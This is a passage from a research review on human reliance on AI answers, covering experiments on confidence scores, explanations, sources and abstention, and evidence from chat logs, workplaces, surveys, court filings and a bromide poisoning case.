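A confidence score can help a person who can't check the answer, as long as it is calibrated. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such scores on 72 people recruited online. Participants saw eight facts about a person from census records, such as occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 people, with feedback, then judged 40 more.

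Participants made their own prediction about each person, then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers confirmed that these figures matched the model's real record, and chose the cases so that low and high confidence came up equally often.

Without the statement, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, and apparently somewhat less often when it was below 60%. The statement worked even for participants who had to choose whether to hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. So people with no training in predicting incomes could use a reliability signal to decide when to rely on the AI.

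But their final decisions were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and people did worse than the AI at every level of confidence. Overall, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Someone who learns that the AI has only a 55% chance of being right gains nothing from rejecting its answer if their own guess is no better.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage. They trained a second model without marital status, the most informative fact, and told these participants that the model lacked it. This made no significant difference either, perhaps because the second model was almost as accurate as the first.

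The participants could not ask anyone else about a doubtful answer, although people often can in everyday life. The man with the mole, for example, can respond to a low score by seeing a dermatologist. The experiment may therefore underestimate how useful a confidence score is to a novice who can get help.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test of feature attribution, using bars to show how much each fact contributed to the prediction. They hoped people would take mixed or weak bars as a sign that a prediction was uncertain. The nine people who saw the bars switched to the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of AI confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

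### What the model's wording conveys

Chatbots rarely display a probability, so users have to infer the model's confidence from the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information is lost this way. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

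The first experiment had 122 participants. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It uses the same measure as the X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues, on which a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

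| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The overestimate is probably largest for novices, because someone who knew the subject could judge the answer without relying on the wording.

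A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Each one began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the rest was long, short or left out. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People's confidence followed the wording closely, which shows that they understood it. But their confidence also rose with length, from a bare statement of certainty to a short explanation to a long one. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on the same measure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

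This experiment paired every question with every wording, so a confident tone was as common on low-confidence answers as on high-confidence ones. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those for "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In these ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. The improvement appeared with all three models, but the reanalysis did not test a chatbot that actually adjusts its tone.

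This experiment, unlike the meal and maze experiments, tested people who were close to real novices, because most lacked specialist knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always copying it.

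Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate either. As in the income experiment, people learned which answers to doubt but had no better answers to replace them with. The researchers had also chosen questions that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered correctly only about half the time, so participants had reason to doubt the answers more often than users usually do.

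Other experiments have tried ways to signal uncertainty in language models' answers, such as hedging in the first person or highlighting doubtful words. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that some of these cues reduced over-reliance and helped users catch errors. However, in one set of trials, highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance but did not reliably improve people's use of correct answers, and it often slowed them down. A simple, permanent disclaimer could also be effective.

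A reader can learn from a number or a hedge that an answer is doubtful, but not why. One method in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes in words the sources of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. Such an explanation might help a novice more than an argument for the verdict, because it could show him what to look up. He would still have to find the information and understand it.

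All these signals depend on the model having a sound estimate of its own reliability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many failures that researchers study separately, including false facts and biased answers, are forms of miscalibration. It also argues that current tests of calibration, which come from classification tasks, miss much of the problem, especially when models act as agents and must decide whether to verify a result or ask for help. A model's confidence scores may therefore be reliable on multiple-choice questions but unreliable on a long answer to a medical question.

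### Giving people something to check against

Outside sources provide information that the model's answer and explanation cannot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources to check the details and took contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

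The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Each answer from Theta was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so the explanations and sources resembled those people see in ordinary use.

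| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

Sources therefore helped participants both to accept correct answers and to reject incorrect ones, which few other remedies have done. The participants were not specialists in the subject, but they could benefit from a source if they could read it and recognise the answer.

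Contradictions in explanations also helped reduce over-reliance. Three of the 12 explanations that supported wrong answers contained statements that could not all be true, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. This fits the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which readers noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps. However, the contradictions here arose naturally and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed.

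Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so links may partly reassure people instead of prompting them to check. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on links. They also cite an evaluation of search engines built on language models, which found that responses frequently contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements.

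Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail to make it easier to check a language model's answers about scientific papers against those papers. It splits each answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the papers, a step that ordinary citations leave to the reader. It then marks claims that the papers do not support and relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

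Twenty-six researchers at a research organisation used PaperTrail for one task and ordinary citations for another. In each task, they questioned the model about some papers and then edited a text it had written. PaperTrail significantly lowered their trust in the model, but it did not measurably change how much of the model's text they altered or how confident they were in the result. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the display cluttered, and they worked under time pressure.

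Lower trust therefore did not lead to less reliance, at least as measured by the number of characters participants changed. This measure is crude because it does not distinguish correcting an error from polishing a sentence. It also gives the same result for someone who checks a correct passage and leaves it alone as for someone who never checks it. With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

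Still, Martin-Boyle and colleagues plausibly argue that people need time and energy to act on their doubts. Rejecting a claim in a draft meant rewriting the passage, which takes more work than choosing a different answer to a question from the one Theta gave. Novices would presumably find the rewriting harder than these researchers did, since they would also have to work out what the passage should say.

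### Changing the display as trust changes

The same display may suit a sceptical user and mislead a trusting one. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore varied the display according to how much people trusted the AI at that moment. They tested lay people with at least an undergraduate degree on school science questions, and doctors on diagnoses. Without AI, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

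For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right about 71% of the time in most versions of the experiment. In one version for lay people, it was right 64% of the time and the confidence it showed was too high.

Doctors' trust in the AI after one problem predicted whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. When the AI contradicted them and was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time otherwise. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

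The researchers then compared three groups. One saw only the AI's answer and confidence, another always saw an explanation as well, and a third saw the explanation only when their trust was very low or very high. The explanation for people with low trust supported the AI's answer, while the one for people with high trust also gave reasons the answer might be wrong, much like the arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

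| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Both kinds of error together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The figures cover only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed and the person's trust was at the relevant extreme. The total of both kinds of error also fell, so the counter-explanations did not simply make people reject more answers, both right and wrong. Always showing an explanation worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

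Making lay people wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy when their trust in the AI was high. When their trust was low, showing them a ten-second message that the AI was thinking made little difference.

These results are promising, but the method would be hard to use in a product. It depends on users rating their trust after every answer, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict moments of high or low trust from behaviour alone. Participants also learned after each problem whether the AI had been right, so they could adjust their trust when it made errors. Someone who asks an AI about a mole may not find out for months whether the answer was right.

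The comparison also has a statistical weakness. The display on one problem can affect trust on the next, so the high-trust moments in one group may involve different people and problems from those in another. Each group had only 20 or 30 people. The lay participants were well educated, and the researchers had chosen school questions that would be understandable, so the results may not carry over to a subject that a novice cannot follow.

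### An AI that sometimes gives no answer

A system can withhold a doubtful answer instead of warning people about it. Withholding is the one remedy that does not require the user to recognise an error, but it could change how people treat the answers they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this side effect in a personal finance experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

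The researchers analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions between the third and the sixth, but the researchers had chosen those two at random. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option they had not chosen. The table shows how often they accepted it.

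| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention clearly differed between people who considered themselves experts and those who did not (*p* = 0.016), but the fall among the self-rated non-experts could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the self-ratings with how often people chose well before seeing advice, they found no such pattern.

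Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI. When these people had first chosen a poor option, they accepted advice at similar rates in both groups before the first abstention (60.6% in the abstention group and 56.7% in the other). Later, the rate was 67.2% with abstention and 41.4% without it. Self-rated experts in the abstention group also reported less mental effort, 2.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 in the other group. Other participants reported 2.81 in both groups.

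Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether letting an AI abstain reduces over-reliance, because the AI's advice was always good. It is mainly evidence about under-reliance among people who feel competent. The AI also abstained at random, while a real system would presumably abstain when it was likely to be wrong.

Novices could gain most from a system that withholds its less confident findings. According to Chapagai and colleagues' figures for the convolutional network in Hanoi, withholding the less confident half of its positive X-ray findings would have removed about 63% of the wrong ones and 33% of the right ones, whatever the user knew about X-rays. But the right findings it withheld would be real abnormalities, so a patient who took the lack of a finding to mean that nothing was wrong could be worse off than one who saw an uncertain warning.

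## Evidence from everyday use: chat logs, workplaces, surveys and case reports

Outside experiments, people often move on from an AI's answer without visibly questioning it, and experts miss some of the same errors as novices. This mostly agrees with the experiments, but it is weaker evidence of over-reliance. Chat logs and case reports come from people who chose their own questions and were affected by the results, which is rarely true of experiments. However, these people were not randomly assigned to different displays, so a difference between two groups may have many causes. Most of these sources also don't record whether the AI was right, so researchers cannot tell over-reliance from sensible acceptance of a good answer.

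### Chat logs

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined what users wrote after 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections. ShareChat contains publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into accepting, checking (such as "What is your source?") and challenging (disputing or correcting the answer).

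Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and carried on without visible objection after the rest. The logs do not record which answers were right, so these figures do not measure how well users told right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbots were right about 70% of the time, users would have questioned roughly this share of answers whether they questioned only the wrong ones or picked the same number at random.

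The "accepting" label is not proof of trust either, because it covers anyone who continues without a visible check, including someone who has just looked up the answer in another window. The logs do not record link clicks or other browsing. Biswas and Lin also left out answers that received no reply, so a user who disbelieved an answer and closed the chat does not appear in the data. A user who types "Are you sure?" does count as checking, even though the question goes to the same system that made the claim.

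The language model's labeling adds some uncertainty. One person reviewed 200 replies with each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

Users also had little to check the answers against. The answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of cases, but only 1.33% included a web address. Biswas and Lin identified the appeals by matching word patterns, and about a third of the matches in a small sample were false. After adjusting for those errors, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to one. Part of this gap may exist because the records do not preserve every source shown on screen. Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources helped people reject wrong answers, but everyday users may often get only a phrase that makes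 an answer sound well sourced.

The wording of an answer poorly predicted what the user did next. After adjustment for factors such as topic and length, the ratio of checking to accepting was only 1.10 times as high for answers that expressed uncertainty as for other answers. In a coarser analysis, the ratio was 1.73 times as high for answers with a web address as for those without one, and users also challenged answers with a web address more often. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. The pattern in the logs does not refute that result, because users who were already sceptical may have asked for the links.

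Much of the questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One plausible reason is that faulty code often fails when run, so a user can discover the error without understanding the answer.

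### Novices and experts at work

The chat logs do not show what users knew about the subject, so they cannot be used to compare novices with experts. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, made that comparison by watching 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent that could write and run code. The sessions were supervised, but the task came from a real hiring test for data scientists. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They were told in the instructions that the data did not show who had left, so they first had to construct a reasonable substitute for this information.

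When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it mistakenly built the substitute from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. For example, such an agent might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver, then "predict" who will leave from their meeting attendance. The resulting model appears more than 90% accurate but has learned nothing about who leaves.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts in this kind of work and 12 as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own experience and skill. The table shows how many in each group worked in each way.

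| | Novices (of 12) | Experts (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Began by pasting in the instructions | 6 | 3 |
| Left the building of the model to the agent | 10 | 3 |
| Reviewed the result superficially | 6 | 3 |
| Reviewed it critically and guided the agent | 0 | 4 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that novices copied and pasted, delegated, and reviewed superficially more often than experts. The groups differed greatly in delegation but hardly in pasting or superficial review. The experts stood out more for giving the agent critical guidance, which half of them did and no novice did. The participant least comfortable with delegating to AI was a novice who read the agent's output carefully but said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

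Novices' work was on average 14.6 percentage points more complete than experts' work, but novices scored 22% on questions about what they had built, compared with 51% for experts. Across both groups, people who did more of the work themselves understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete work and scored zero for understanding. The time limit probably made this trade-off stronger, since real applicants had several days.

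Expertise gave little protection against the agent's mistake. Of the 15 participants who built a model, seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts had the flaw in theirs, and none of those 11 noticed it. Two novices had the AI check its own work, but neither found the flaw. Three experts also scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

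Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI with this kind of work were more confident in what they produced (correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably better. Ma and colleagues present all these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, but the missed flaw is consistent with the mammography experiments, in which even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

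Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, asked users of a business software platform to answer timed certification questions with help from the platform's AI assistant. Experts mainly used the assistant to confirm their answers, and they were more likely than others to recognise and ignore its false statements. This matches the experiments on diagnosis but adds little support to their findings, because the analysis covered only 13 people, four of them experts, and the paper does not report how many false statements each group caught.

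The study also suggests that novices can be hard to identify from chat logs. Novices often copied the exam questions almost word for word, although the researchers had asked them not to. Their messages were therefore longer and more technical than the experts', and a language model rated the novices' messages as showing more expertise.

### What people report about their checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Respondents described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated how confident they were that the AI could do each task, that they could do it themselves and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves.

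This fits the experiments in which people with more knowledge were quicker to question an AI. But people may also be more confident in AI on tasks it does well, where there is less need to check. The survey did not establish whether the AI's output was right. "Critical thinking" included setting a clear goal and improving a prompt, as well as checking the output. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 respondents described comparing the AI's output with outside sources.

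Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, asked 891 students in the United States and Türkiye the same three confidence questions as Lee and colleagues. Confidence did not directly predict whether the students reported thinking critically. This need not conflict with the earlier survey, in which confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself had opposite associations with critical thinking. Akgun and Toker combined the three ratings into one score, which could hide both associations. They also asked about confidence in general, while Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks.

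Most people say they check AI answers at least some of the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the same month that asked Americans an open question about checking. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes.

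The two figures may differ partly because of how the researchers asked. Warren and colleagues listed seven ways to verify an answer, including discussing the topic with a friend, which makes it easy to remember having done at least one. Neither figure contradicts the 28.7% from the chat logs, because that is a share of answers rather than people, and someone who checks one answer in 50 still counts among the 94.7%.

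People's reasons for checking AI answers suggest why novices might miss errors. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Someone who knows little about the subject will seldom have that reason. Others said they did not check because they trusted AI, and one said "it has access to the entire internet". In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy, but the survey did not test whether they could.

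Ma and colleagues compared what participants said with what they did. Before the session, participants rated how much control they usually kept when working with AI, and the researchers later rated the session on the same five-point scale. Novices' ratings were on average 1.08 points higher than the researchers', while experts' were 0.12 points lower. This may be partly because participants were describing their usual work, not an unfamiliar task. But if novices generally overstate their involvement, they will look more careful in surveys than they are.

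Self-reports still contain some information. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports that people who rated themselves higher on a scale of critical thinking about AI verified answers more often and were more accurate at fact-checking.

Few studies directly compare people with more and less knowledge, and those that do are small. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people who had used an AI system for reviewing research rated how much they trusted its output without further human checking. One of the two highest ratings was given by 43.5% of non-researchers and 30.0% of researchers, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people, some participants who were less skilled with data were more willing to leave fact-checking entirely to the AI.

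### Invented cases in court

Court filings are among the best-documented examples of AI errors in real use, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the database contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, most involving people who represented themselves.

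Lawyers made many of these mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports 1,058 American cases as of the start of June 2026, about 60% involving self-represented people and 40% involving lawyers.

This split does not show which group was more likely to accept false citations, because the database leaves out AI-assisted filings that had no errors. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes Stanford University research on civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third of the lawsuits showed signs of AI use. If self-represented people filed three AI-assisted documents for every one that lawyers filed, their 60% share of the cases in the database would mean that they appeared there half as often per document as lawyers did.

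The counts also miss false citations that nobody noticed or that no judge wrote about, because Charlotin tracks court decisions. The database contains some coding errors too. Stanford CIS (2025) took 117 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals from it and had to remove three, because two actually concerned self-represented people and one was a duplicate.

Even so, the cases show that people who know a subject do not always check an AI's claims about it. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so those who cited invented ones probably did not check, as automation bias would predict. A self-represented person can also search for a case by name, using free tools that Hicks describes. But Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that harm the client in ways that are easy to miss, and a person without legal training would have much more trouble recognising those.

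### A case of bromide poisoning

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months eating sodium bromide, bought online, instead of table salt. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning and kept him in hospital for three weeks.

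The doctors did not have his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not know exactly what he had asked or what answer he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

A single case cannot show how often chatbot advice causes harm, and people who receive good advice rarely appear in case reports. If the man received a similar answer, it may have been accurate, because bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The danger would then have come from what the answer left out. This would fit the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which most readers did not notice when a step was missing. The man had studied nutrition at college, but he apparently did not know that bromide was unsafe to eat.
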